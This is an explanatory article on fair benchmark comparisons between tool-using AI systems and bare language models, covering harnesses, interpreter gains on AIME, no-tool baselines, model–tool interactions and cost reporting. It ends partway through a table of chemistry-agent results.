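# Comparing AI systems that use tools with models that do not: how to make the evaluation fair

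## Models, tools and harnesses: what a benchmark score measures

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for marking the answers. In early comparisons of language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive), each model read a question and wrote an answer without any help. Many systems now search the web, run code or consult other AI models before they answer. Their scores often appear beside those of models that did none of this, and readers tend to attribute the whole difference to the models.

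OpenAI (2025) reported that its o4-mini model scored 99.5% on AIME 2025, a mathematics exam for high-school students, when it could use a Python interpreter to run code. Its o3 model scored 98.4% with the same tool. Each score is the percentage of single attempts that gave the right answer. OpenAI cautioned that access to a computer makes the exam much easier, and that the results "should not be compared to the performance of models without tool access".

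OpenAI also published scores for the same exam without tools. In an August table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), o4-mini has 92.7% on AIME 2025, o3 has 88.9%, and GPT-5, the new flagship, has 94.6%. Suppose a reader ignores the caveat and sets o4-mini's 99.5% beside GPT-5's 94.6%. The smaller, older model now looks 4.9 points better. Without tools it was 1.9 points worse. The interpreter was worth about 6.8 points to o4-mini, and 6.8 minus 1.9 is 4.9, so the tool accounts for the entire lead and also hides a deficit. (The 6.8 is an estimate. OpenAI ran o4-mini at high reasoning effort both times, but the subtraction assumes that nothing else differed except the interpreter.)

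In OpenAI's chart of results with tools, gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download, scored 98.7% on the same exam, which also beats GPT-5 without tools. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, gpt-oss-20b scored 71.5% and GPT-5 scored 85.7% when neither had tools.

### What an interpreter changes in a mathematics exam

The AIME has 15 questions and lasts three hours. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) forbids calculators. To find how many numbers below some bound have a certain property, a student therefore needs an idea that makes the counting unnecessary, while anyone with a code interpreter can write a program to count them.

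Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, explain why this matters so much for language models. A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it can handle only a limited number at a time. A Python loop that checks every number up to ten million takes a few dozen tokens to write. A model that makes the same checks in prose has to write out each one, so the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of cases and soon exceeds any limit. Lin and Xu call a strategy *feasible* for a model under a token budget B if the model has some chance of producing a version of it that uses at most B tokens in total, counting the prompt, the model's own text and everything that passes to and from the tool. If the prose version of a strategy grows with the size of the problem, there is always a size at which the strategy is no longer feasible in text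 but is still feasible in code. This assumes that the program's output is short. A program that printed all ten million checks would use up the budget too.

They found three habits in the solutions of a model they had trained to use Python:

- Reasoning first, then search. On one geometry problem the model derived an equation by hand and then wrote code to run through all the candidate pairs of whole numbers.
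- Testing a guess. The model got a candidate value, the square root of 3, from a simple case, tried it numerically on others, and only then set about a proof.
- Handing over long calculations in which a slip would ruin the answer.

Only the last of these is what people usually mean by a calculator. The other two change which methods the model can use, and this helped even on problems that look unsuited to computation. On the most abstract problems in a set of 512 hard competition questions, the tool-using model still led by about 9% when each model had 256 attempts at every problem. The size of that lead needs some caution because it reflects both the interpreter and a difference in training. Lin and Xu label the text-only model as Qwen3-8B, the model they started from, whereas the tool-using model had received further training.

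The effect of a Python interpreter on a benchmark score varies by model. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) compares the same models with and without Python on 1,000 problems from several competitions. Another language model had judged that Python would help with these problems but could not solve them alone. Of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, 13 met this criterion. With Python, o4-mini's score rose from 45.1% to 64.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's barely changed, from 45.4% to 45.7%, and GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 30.0% to 28.7%.

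The paper also examines how the models reached their correct answers. With the interpreter on, models often enumerated cases where a proof was needed, and assumed that a pattern that held in every case they tried would always hold. A marker who sees only the final answer, a number between 0 and 999, cannot tell whether the model derived it or found it by search. A second model, acting as judge, preferred the reasoning written without tools for five of the seven models tested. The two exceptions, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, also gained the most in accuracy, so the harm to reasoning is less uniform than the paper's summary suggests.

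### The parts of a system

A *bare model* is a single model that answers using only its input and its parameters, the numbers set during training. Some authors call it a monolithic model. The o4-mini that scored 92.7% was a bare model.

A *tool* is a program or service outside the model that the model can call and whose output it reads, such as a Python interpreter or a search engine. Some tools are themselves trained models, such as an object detector that returns the position of every car in a photograph, or a classifier that returns the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray. We call these tools *expert models*. We distinguish them from other tools because they add skill learned in training, whereas an interpreter only runs the code that the calling model writes.

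The *tool set* is the complete list of tools a system may call, with their versions, descriptions and limits. "Python with the SymPy algebra library, no internet connection, 60 seconds per run" is a nearly complete example, but "Python" alone is not enough.

All of this requires software around the model, called the *harness*. It builds the model's prompt, passes on its tool calls, manages its context and determines when the run stops. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, and Anthropic's Claude Code are both harnesses. Many people call the same thing a *scaffold*, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes that usage is unsettled. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this agent harness, which helps produce the answers, from the evaluation harness, which assigns the tasks, records the runs and grades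 them.

A benchmark score belongs to a *configuration*, which is one model with one tool set, one harness and one budget (the tokens, time, money or attempts it may use). Anthropic makes nearly the same point about agents, which are systems that act over many steps. It says that evaluating an agent means evaluating "the harness and the model working together". *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines an agent as a model paired with a harness, where the model part may consist of several models.

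Published tables rarely have room for all this detail. OpenAI's August table marks tool access on many of its rows: "no tools" for AIME and GPQA, "with python tool only" for the research-level problems of FrontierMath, and "python enabled" for a test of reading charts. Within each of those rows, every model has the same tool access. But each model's column mixes scores from several configurations, so a number copied without its row label loses the condition needed to interpret it. People who build these systems also have trouble interpreting scores. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes developers who see a composite score move by a few points and don't know why.

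### The tool loop, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex CLI works internally. Other harnesses differ in detail but use much the same loop.

1. The harness builds the prompt. In Codex this holds instructions (by default a set that belongs to the particular model), the list of tools, a note on what the sandbox permits, the current folder and finally the user's request. Each tool that Codex itself defines has an entry with a name, a description and the parameters it takes. The entry for the shell, which runs commands on the user's machine, has a command, a working folder and a time limit.
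2. The model reads the prompt and writes either a final message or a tool call. The call is only a piece of text in an agreed format. Nothing has run yet.
3. The harness picks out the call and passes it to the program, which runs it.
4. The harness adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole, now longer, text back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message with no tool call in it, or until it reaches a limit on steps, time or tokens. A single request can involve hundreds of calls. When the text nears a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter stand-in and carries on.

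A worked example that OpenAI published with the April 2025 announcement shows the loop. The task was to construct a degree-19 polynomial with certain properties and give its value at 19. o3 reasoned in text and settled on a known family, the Dickson polynomials. It then wrote a short Python function, and the interpreter returned a 25-digit number, which went back into o3's context. o3 ran six pieces of code in all, including one that only printed the number again and another that put separators between its digits.

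OpenAI presented this alongside an attempt by the older model o1, which used no tools and got the problem wrong. Python would not have prevented this failure, because o1 chose an unsuitable polynomial and calculated its 25-digit value for that polynomial correctly.

### Where two systems with the same model part ways

Every step of the loop involves choices that the model does not make. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists them: what goes into the context, how tool calls run, how the harness parses the model's output, when it retries, how it summarises and when it stops. The table gives an example for each step, mostly from OpenAI's own notes. SWE-bench Verified, which appears in the table, tests whether a system can fix real software bugs.

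| Step | What can differ | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| Building the prompt | The instructions | OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt on SWE-bench Verified that stressed checking its solutions; the same prompt did not help o3 |
| Listing the tools | Which tools appear, and with what settings | The sample tool list in Bolin includes web search with external web access turned off |
| Writing the call | The format the model must use | OpenAI let GPT-5 write calls in plain text instead of the structured format JSON; its SWE-bench Verified score stayed about the same |
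| Running the call | The program behind the tool's name | In April 2025 ChatGPT and OpenAI's interface for developers used different search engines, according to OpenAI |
| Returning the output | How much of the history the model can still see | A context of 256,000 tokens raised o4-mini's solve rate on SWE-bench Verified by about 3%, and o3's by less than 1%, in tests by OpenAI |
| Stopping | Who or what ends the run | Codex continues until the model writes a message with no tool call, as Bolin describes |

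The effects in the table are small or unmeasured, but Zhang and colleagues collect cases in which changing only the harness moved a score by more than ten points. The entry for longer context is perhaps the most informative, because the same change helped one model several times as much as the other.

### How toolkits end up unequal

In some comparisons, such as the AIME one, one side has no tools at all. This kind is the easiest to spot, provided whoever reports the scores says which side had tools.

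A mismatch is harder to notice when both systems have tools but not the same ones. Two systems "with search" may query different search engines, and for that reason OpenAI warned that outsiders might not reproduce its browsing results exactly. Two systems "with Python" may have different libraries. o3 used SymPy to list its polynomial's coefficients, and in an interpreter without SymPy it would have had to write the code for that algebra itself. The experiment by Fatahi Bayat and colleagues is careful within each model, but its comparisons across companies have this mismatch because every model used its own developer's interpreter. GPT-5 gained 4.4 points from having an interpreter, and Claude Opus 4 gained 12.5. The scores don't show whether Claude gained more because Anthropic's interpreter was better or because Claude had more room to improve, having started at 28.0% compared with GPT-5's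 67.5%.

The remaining case is a tool set that contains a strong model. If a language model sends an X-ray to a specialist classifier and repeats the verdict, its score on an X-ray benchmark is largely the classifier's. A bare model that has to read the image itself is then really being compared with the classifier. The same thing happens in software work, where a harness may include a subagent, a helper that runs its own loop and reports back. Zhang and colleagues cite a code-search subagent that added 2.1 to 2.2 points across models on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro and reversed the order of two of them, MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. A gain that nearly uniform can reorder two models that both receive it only if they started within about a tenth of a point of each other. Otherwise the reversal must come from giving the subagent to only one of them.

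## Deciding which question the comparison should answer

People use the same table of scores for different purposes. A researcher wants to know which model is better, a tool developer wants to know what the tools added, and a customer wants to know which system to buy. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar confusion, in which readers take a single score as a property of the model, a measure of the field's progress, or a property of the agent that someone will deploy. Only the last reading is well defined without further runs. Each question needs its own pair of scores, and a pair that answers one can mislead about the others.

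### The three questions as differences

S(m, t) is the score of model m with tool set t on a fixed benchmark, and S(m, 0) is that model's score with no tools. The notation omits the harness and the budget, which should be the same for all scores being subtracted unless someone is choosing between options that differ in them.

- Which model is better? S(A, t) − S(B, t), with two models and one tool set.
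- What do the tools add? S(m, t) − S(m, 0), with one model run both ways.
- Which complete system should someone use? S(A, a) − S(B, b), where a and b are the toolkits that come with each model, together with the cost of each system.

The answer to the first question can change with t. A ranking without tools and a ranking with a search engine are both legitimate, and they may disagree. The choice of t also affects how far apart the models can score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares harnesses that leave different shares of the work to the model. Average scores are highest, and the models tie, in the harness that performs every critical step itself. A comparison meant to rank models therefore needs a harness that leaves some of the work to them.

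*Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (Soni, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the second question. The researchers added visual web browsing, a search service and a reader for files such as PDFs and spreadsheets to OpenHands, an agent for writing software. To see what the additions did, they ran the old and new versions with the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their best results, such as 51.2% on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, came from the newer Claude Sonnet 4, so the 1.3-point lead over the best earlier system on GAIA bears only on the third question. Even the comparison with the same model doesn't quite isolate the tools, because the harness also changed. The new version receives a planning prompt at regular intervals and drops old web pages from its context.

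For the third question, the toolkits may differ because the user gets each model together with its toolkit, but cost now matters. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) distinguish model evaluation, a scientific question, from downstream evaluation, which informs a purchase. They would keep dollar costs out of model evaluation because prices fall over time and some developers benefit from economies of scale. In downstream evaluation, the buyer needs to measure cost, and stand-ins for it can mislead. For example, the model developer Mistral published a chart that used the number of active parameters (those a model uses for each token) in place of cost. On that chart, its Mixtral 8x7B looks about as cheap as Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral.

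Kapoor and colleagues also show how a reasonable test of accuracy can mislead a buyer about cost. On NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels, giving a model the whole book was about as accurate as using a retrieval tool to fetch only the relevant passages. Retrieval cost half as much, but NovelQA asks all its questions about a book at once, so a model given the whole book has to process it only once. Real users ask one question at a time, and under those conditions retrieval cost less than a twentieth as much.

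Some evaluations now report cost for every combination of model and scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists each combination's accuracy and cost, and marks those with the best accuracy for their cost. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for 66 configurations. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 60.3% at $4.66 per task in a harness called PI, and 52.4% at $19.94 per task in DeepSeek Harness. A buyer can act on those figures without knowing which part of the harness caused the difference.

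### A worked example with four scores

The numbers in this example are invented.

| | No tools | With tools | Gain from tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 72 | 12 |
| Model B | 64 | 70 | 6 |
| A minus B | −4 | 2 | 6 |

Suppose A scores 72 with tools and B scores 64 without them, so the headline result is an 8-point lead for A. On equal terms, A trails by 4 points when neither model has tools and leads by only 2 when both do.

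How much of the 8 points comes from the model and how much from the tools? There are two ways to get from bare B to A with tools:

1. Change the model first. The score drops from 64 to 60, and adding the tools then raises it to 72. The model contributes −4 and the tools contribute 12.
2. Add the tools first. The score rises from 64 to 70, and changing the model then raises it to 72. The tools contribute 6 and the model contributes 2.

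Both splits add up to 8, and the arithmetic favours neither. They differ because the tools are worth 12 points to A and only 6 to B. The gap between those gains is the *interaction*, the extent to which the effect of a tool set depends on the model that uses it:

[S(A, t) − S(A, 0)] − [S(B, t) − S(B, 0)] = 12 − 6 = 6

The two splits would agree if the interaction were zero. Evaluators can also list the interaction separately, which gives −4 for the model without tools, 6 for the tools as B uses them, and 6 for the interaction.

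Someone who needs a single split can average the two, which gives −1 for the model and +9 for the tools. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a joint result by averaging over the orders in which the contributors could have joined. The averages in the table give the same figures, since A averages 66 and B averages 67, while scores average 71 with tools and 62 without. The average split gives both orders equal weight, but the −1 doesn't match the gap between the models in either condition, and it doesn't show that they change places when tools are added. So the four scores should appear beside it.

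Papers also calculate interactions in more than one way. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates one for each pairing of model and harness. It takes the share of the pairing's runs that finish properly, subtracts the model's average and the harness's average, and adds the overall average. For A with tools in the invented example, the same formula gives 72 − 66 − 71 + 66.5 = 1.5, a quarter of the 6 points calculated above from the same four scores.

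### What two scores cannot settle

If only the two headline scores are public, A's score without tools (x) and B's score with tools (y) are unknown. The first split becomes (x − 64) + (72 − x) and the second becomes (y − 64) + (72 − y). Both equal 8 whatever x and y are, so a reader cannot work out which model is better without tools, which is better with them, what the tools add to either model, or how large the interaction is. For example, the headline gap would still be 8 points if x were 71 and y were 65, but A would lead by 7 points in both conditions and the tools would add only 1 point to each model.

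If tools never lower a score, x is at most 72 and y is at least 64, so A's lead on equal terms, with or without tools, is at most the headline figure of 8 points. That assumption is often reasonable, but it can fail. GPT-4.1-mini lost 1.3 points when Fatahi Bayat and colleagues gave it Python.

A third score helps only partly. With the three scores in the AIME comparison, we can split o4-mini's lead one way, into −1.9 points for the model and +6.8 for the interpreter. To calculate the other split, or to judge which model is better when both have an interpreter, we would also need GPT-5's score with Python.

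Public leaderboards are missing many combinations of model and scaffold. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and found that 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. For most runs, how credit is split between model and scaffold therefore depends mainly on the assumptions of the statistical method and very little on the data. Someone has to run the missing combinations, because more benchmarks with the same gaps would not help. The test environment Corral does this by varying model and scaffold independently on a fixed set of tasks. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), which describes Corral, notes that researchers rarely say directly how much of a gain comes from the model and how much from the scaffold.

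### The objection that model and harness cannot be separated

Some researchers would reject the first question. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) starts from the premise that a raw model is not an agent. *AlphaDiana* (2026) goes further and argues that once a model acts in an environment and keeps a lasting state, "the object of evaluation is no longer just the model". On this view, no particular share of an agent's score belongs to its model, just as no particular share of a rectangle's area belongs to its width.

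Someone choosing a product gets the model and the harness together and needs only the combined result. Zhang and colleagues, who want every score to come with a description of its harness, accept this for deployment but reply that a ranking of models has to isolate the model's contribution. Nobody can divide the rectangle's area between width and height, but anyone can check which of two widths gives the larger area at a given height. The difference S(A, t) − S(B, t) is a comparison of that kind. It measures the effect of replacing one model with another and keeping everything else the same, as teams do when they upgrade the model inside an existing agent.

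The reply depends on the same t being fair to both models. That is doubtful when developers train a model with particular tools, because the model may learn the conventions of those tools along with the task.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, tested this in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B with 13 tools, then tested it with the same functions renamed and grouped into five tools. After training in a harness that gave each tool a one-line description, the model completed 2.7% of the tasks with the new tools, compared with 13.5% without any of this training. A second training method left the model writing calls in an invalid format 81% of the time, and some of them named tools that existed in neither version. Success fell less when the training harness had fuller descriptions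 and listed the currently valid tools. With the second method, it dropped from 86.9% with the original tools to 69.6% with the new ones.

The effect also appears in ordinary coding harnesses. In *Polar*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran another small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on SWE-bench Verified. It solved 34.6% of the tasks in Qwen Code, the harness made for its own family of models, but only 3.8% in OpenAI's Codex. A comparison that used Codex as the common harness would have placed the model near the bottom, although it could fix about a third of the bugs in Qwen Code. Training in Codex raised its Codex score to 26.4%, while the same kind of training in Qwen Code raised its score there by only 0.6 points. This suggests that much of the 22.6-point gain in Codex came from learning how Codex works. The evidence is incomplete because Xu and colleagues report each trained version only in the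 harness used to train it, so the Codex-trained model's score in Qwen Code is missing.

Training in several harnesses might make a model less dependent on any of them. The developers of KAT-Coder, a coding model, took this approach, and *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model trained in one harness often learns to solve tasks only under that harness's conventions. A controlled test in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) found only small gains. Le, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on records from four harnesses, using two ways of calculating rewards. The model's average score in those harnesses rose by 0.48 points with one method and 0.77 with the other, and there was no clear gain in a fifth harness that it had not seen. By comparison, its scores in the best and worst of the four harnesses differed by 7.13 points. The model solved fewer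 than one task in ten in each of the four, so the result may not carry over to stronger models.

Leading commercial models seem less tied to their developers' harnesses. Li and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra in Codex, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, and both models in four other harnesses, on three benchmarks. GPT did not get its best score in Codex on any of them. Claude got its best score in Claude Code on two, but on the third, Terminal-Bench 4, it solved 36 of 63 tasks in OpenHands and 31 in Claude Code. Gaps of this size could be partly due to chance, because the study counted only one run per task. Even so, the results are reason enough not to assume that a developer's own harness is the best one for its model.

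The reply to the objection therefore holds, but with a condition. Let a and b now stand for the packages of tools and harness that developers used to train A and B, respectively. We can then compare the models in two ways, S(A, a) − S(B, a) and S(A, b) − S(B, b), each of which gives one model the advantage of familiar tools. If A leads in both, it is the better model with either package, and the objection has little force for that pair. If each model leads only with its own package, which model is better depends on the tools, and it is more useful to compare the complete systems, S(A, a) − S(B, b). How often the order reverses is still in dispute. Li and colleagues found that Claude led GPT in one harness and trailed it by 30 points in another, whereas Bulut found only 2 reversals in 15 comparisons, both between models with similar scores.

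Sometimes a developer offers a model only inside its own product, so outsiders can't combine the model or its harness with others. A study can still include the product as a complete system. *When Agents Fail* reports two pairings of a model with its developer's harness this way, as references outside the grid of crossed models and harnesses.

### Which design each question requires

The invented headline compares A with tools to B without tools. That comparison fits only the last row of this guide, and it would still need to include the costs.

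| Question | Runs required | What to keep the same | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is better? | Both models with one tool set; if developers trained them with different tools, both models in both packages | Tool set, harness, budget and test items | The difference, with the tool set for which it holds |
| What do the tools add? | One model with and without the tools on the same items (*paired runs*) | Model, budget, test items and the rest of the harness | The gain, with the model that achieved it |
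| How much of a lead came from the tools? | Both models, each with and without the tools | Harness, budget and test items | All four scores and both splits |
| Which system should someone use? | Each system as the user would get it, on tasks like the user's own | Test items and marking | Score and cost per task, with token counts so that others can update the prices |

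## Choosing a fair baseline without tools

The gain from tools is S(m, t) − S(m, 0), so it depends as much on the score without tools as on the score with them. If a poor prompt lowers the no-tool score by five points, the measured gain from tools will be five points too high.

The choice of baseline can reverse a result. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies*, Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) tested Google's Flan-PaLM-62B on MuSiQue, whose questions each require several separate facts. One prompt showed the model how to split a question into smaller ones and look each one up with Google Search. The model averaged an F1 score of 13.8 with this prompt and 6.7 with the same prompt but no search. (F1 gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the reference answer.) Search seems to have doubled the score by that comparison, but the model averaged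 23.8 without any tool when the prompt gave examples of ordinary step-by-step reasoning (*chain-of-thought* prompting).

### Four baselines and what each measures

A *no-tool baseline* is the result a model gets without tools, which evaluators compare with the result of a system that uses tools. Researchers use at least four kinds.

| Baseline | How to run it | What the gain over it measures |
|---|---|---|
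| Calls disabled | Keep the tool prompt, but never run the tool | The value of the tool's output to a model already working in the tool format |
| Free-form reasoning | Give the model the best available prompt for working without tools | What someone gains by adding tools to the model |
| Tools removed | Take a model trained with tools and delete the tools from its prompt | What access to tools adds once training is over |
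| Trained without tools | Train a second copy of the model on the same data, without tools | What tools add during training and use together |

Developers usually train commercial models with tools, so the free-form and tools-removed baselines are nearly the same for those models. The difference matters mainly to researchers who train their own models.

One possible baseline keeps the tool-use format but disables the calls. Jacovi and colleagues had the model guess what the tool would have returned, while other researchers return a fixed, useless reply. Either way, the model has to work in a format designed for a tool it doesn't have. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Are Tools All We Need?*, using grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K with distracting sentences added. The small model Qwen3-4B solved 85.4% of the problems with chain-of-thought, 52.1% with a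 calculator, and 30.6% when its calculator calls returned only a placeholder. With the working calculator, it therefore scored 21.4 points higher than with calls disabled, but 33.4 points lower than with chain-of-thought. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) reports a milder form of the problem, in which describing an image-zooming tool to two models but forbidding its use cut their accuracy by 5.8% and 13.0%.

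This baseline is not always weak, and it can help to explain where a gain comes from. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, wanted to know whether models benefit from writing code or from running it. On 40 kinds of algorithmic task, six models averaged 17.2% when they reasoned in words and 17.4% when they wrote a program and worked out its result themselves. When Python ran the same programs, the average was 48.8%. Almost all of the gain therefore came from running the code. (Every condition required answers in a fixed structure, so 17.2% may not be the best these models could do in free text.)

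A model that reasons freely without tools is the baseline most readers have in mind when they ask whether tools help. Tool-using models usually reason between calls, so the baseline has to let the model reason too. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026), a study of chain-of-thought without tools, found that a prompt asking for only the final answer doesn't remove reasoning evenly, because many models ignore it. The study compared this baseline with one that began the answer for the model and cut it off after a few words. The commercial model Qwen4-Max gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought over the first baseline and 16.0 points over the second. Among 29 other models, switching baselines changed which of two models gained more in about one pair in five.

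One clean baseline is the same model with its tools removed. *PRIOR* (2026) ran each trained model twice on the same 6,431 questions, once with tools for zooming and running code and once with the tool definitions deleted. It kept the decoding settings and scoring the same and counted every question, including those the model answered without calling a tool when it had them.

Training with tools could weaken a model's reasoning without them, which would make the model with its tools removed an unfairly low baseline. Two results suggest that this doesn't have to happen. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), tool-trained models matched the models they started from on standard benchmarks when tested without tools. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) reports 96.9% accuracy for a tool-trained agent with its tools disabled, compared with 97.2% for the version without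 tools. That agent's training deliberately mixed examples with and without tools, so the result may not hold for a model that had tools throughout training.

Lin and Xu trained a text-only copy of Qwen3-8B without tools, on the same 10,000 problems as their tool-using model. They did not use this baseline in the comparison with 256 attempts per problem described earlier.

*AgentMath* (2025) compares two models trained on the same 20,000 examples. The model that could run code scored 60.5% on AIME 2024 and 53.3% on AIME 2025, while the text-only model scored 57.1% and 49.2%. The text-only model then reached 68.7% and 57.5% after 1,600 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. A fair comparison therefore needs the same amount of training as well as the same data.

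The last two baselines can give different results. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a model trained with tools gradually stopped using them, so removing them at the end would probably have changed little. A copy trained without tools scored 58.1%, 1.1 points below the first model. The researchers think early practice with tools helped the first model learn, though a gap this small could also be due to chance. The Pure-Text Reasoner in *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) is another model trained without tools for this sort of comparison.

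### The 2023 study of tool strategies

Jacovi and colleagues wrote at a time when most models learned to use a tool from a few examples in the prompt. Researchers had proposed many such strategies and usually found that theirs beat a no-tool baseline. The study compared five of them:

- *SelfAsk*: the model splits the question into smaller ones and calls the tool on each.
- *Inline*: the model writes a call in square brackets inside its answer, and the harness inserts the result.
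- *Interleaving*: the harness uses each step of the model's reasoning as a search query.
- *Check & Fix*: after each step, the model checks its work against the tool's output and rewrites the step if it is wrong.
- *RARR*: the model finishes its answer, writes questions about its own claims, searches for evidence and corrects what the evidence contradicts.

The baselines were chain-of-thought and the SelfAsk and Inline prompts with tool calls disabled. All five tool strategies used Google Search for questions about facts (StrategyQA and MuSiQue). SelfAsk, Interleaving and RARR work only with search, so for arithmetic (GSM8K and DROP) the researchers tested only Inline and Check & Fix, both with the same calculator. The four models were GPT-3, Flan-UL2-20B and two sizes of Flan-PaLM. The researchers wrote 184 new demonstrations, because the models had probably seen the published ones in training,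 and tested prompts with three, five and seven demonstrations. They ran 342 experiments, most with 250 or 500 questions.

They designed the study to avoid five pitfalls that they had found in earlier work.

| Pitfall | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Changing the tool along with the strategy for using it | Give every strategy the same tools |
| Forcing the no-tool baseline into the tool strategy's format | Test several baselines, both free-form and structured |
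| Relying on one model | Test several models if possible |
| Relying on one prompt and one set of examples | Test several sets of examples |
| Ignoring cost | Count the tokens that each strategy reads and writes |

Overall, tools did not improve on the baselines. The next table shows the strategy with the best average score for each model and dataset. "No tools (Inline)" means the Inline prompt with tool calls disabled.

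| Model | StrategyQA | MuSiQue | DROP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | No tools (Inline) | Inline | No tools (Inline) | Check & Fix |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | No tools (chain-of-thought) | RARR | No tools (Inline) | No tools (Inline) |
| Flan-PaLM-62B | No tools (chain-of-thought) | Check & Fix | No tools (chain-of-thought) | Inline |
| Flan-UL2-20B | No tools (Inline) | No tools (chain-of-thought) | No tools (Inline) | Inline |

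A baseline wins in 10 of the 16 cells. One of these wins is doubtful, because the full results omit Flan-UL2-20B on DROP on the grounds that the model could not do the task with these prompts. Chain-of-thought and Inline were each the best baseline in half of the cells, so a researcher who tried only one of them would often have understated what the model could do without tools.

Some of the six wins for tools are more convincing than others. On GSM8K, the calculator's lead over the best baseline was 0.1 points for Flan-PaLM-62B and 0.3 for GPT-3. Its 6.1-point lead for Flan-UL2-20B came from the three-example prompt, where chain-of-thought scored only 7.2%. With five or seven examples, chain-of-thought was slightly ahead. The three wins on MuSiQue, by 2.2 to 5.1 points, are better evidence that search helped, although the comparison there included at least five tool strategies and only three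 baselines, which gave the tools more chances to win.

Tools also did not help more on questions that involved obscure subjects or large numbers, where the researchers had expected the biggest gains. The models usually called the tools, but often used them badly. In a sample of 50 errors, wrong inputs to the tool accounted for about 60% of the failures with search and 80% of those with the calculator.

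The tools also used many more tokens. In the search experiments with Flan-PaLM-540B, the prompt averaged 353 tokens without tools, 1,399 with SelfAsk and 4,729 with RARR. Overall, Jacovi and colleagues estimate that models with tools read 5 to 10 times as many tokens and wrote 2 to 5 times as many. These figures don't fully support the claim of "orders of magnitude" in their abstract. With the same number of tokens, the model without tools could have attempted each question several times.

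### Does the result still hold?

Most current models learn to use tools in training. In *Few-shot tool-use doesn't really work (yet)* (2024), Jacovi already considered this more promising than putting examples in a prompt. The gains described earlier, such as o4-mini's 6.8 points on AIME 2025, support that view. Tong and colleagues measured a 31-point gain, far larger than any in the table above. The 2023 scores therefore can't be used to predict whether a current model will benefit from tools.

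But a model can still score higher without tools. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1-mini, which solved 90.7% of their GSM8K problems with chain-of-thought and 76.6% with the calculator. A likely reason is that the model hardly needed a calculator. With chain-of-thought, it solved 95% of the problems that it solved with a working calculator but not with the placeholder. The distracting sentences don't explain the gap, which was even wider on the base version of the problems. Weaker models can also struggle with the tool format. In *AgroTools* (2026), a benchmark of agricultural tasks, tools raised the scores of 10 out of 13 models and lowered those of the other three. One of the three, Janus-Pro-7B, fell from 13.88 to 1.86 on one measure, and the researchers suspect that long tool instructions were part of the cause.

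The five recommendations still apply because they don't depend on how a model learned to use tools. However, how often tools beat a strong baseline has changed, and now depends heavily on whether the task requires something the model can't do alone.

### A chemistry agent against its own base model

In *Tooling or Not Tooling?* (2025), Yu, Baker and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a set of 29 tools, including Python, web search, a database of compounds and programs that predict chemical reactions. They called the agent ChemAgent in this paper and ChemToolAgent in another version, also titled *ChemToolAgent* (2024). The baseline was the same two models without tools, reasoning step by step and giving their final answers in a set format.

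The specialised tasks came from SMolInstruct, which has 14 types of problem about molecules and reactions. The general questions came from three sets of exam-style problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four of the specialised tasks and all three general sets.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude alone | Claude with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a molecule from its structure code | 0.0 | 70.0 | 2.0 | 70.0 |
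| Predicting side effects | 44.0 | 70.0 | 62.0 | 68.0 |
| Predicting the product of a reaction | 12.0 | 78.0 | 22.0 | 80.0 |
| Finding the reactants for a product | 0.0 | 42.0 | 0.0 | 42.0 |
| MMLU-Chemistry (school and college) | 80.5 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| SciBench-Chemistry (college calculations) | 60.7 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
| GPQA-Chemistry (graduate level) | 40.5 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 45.9 |

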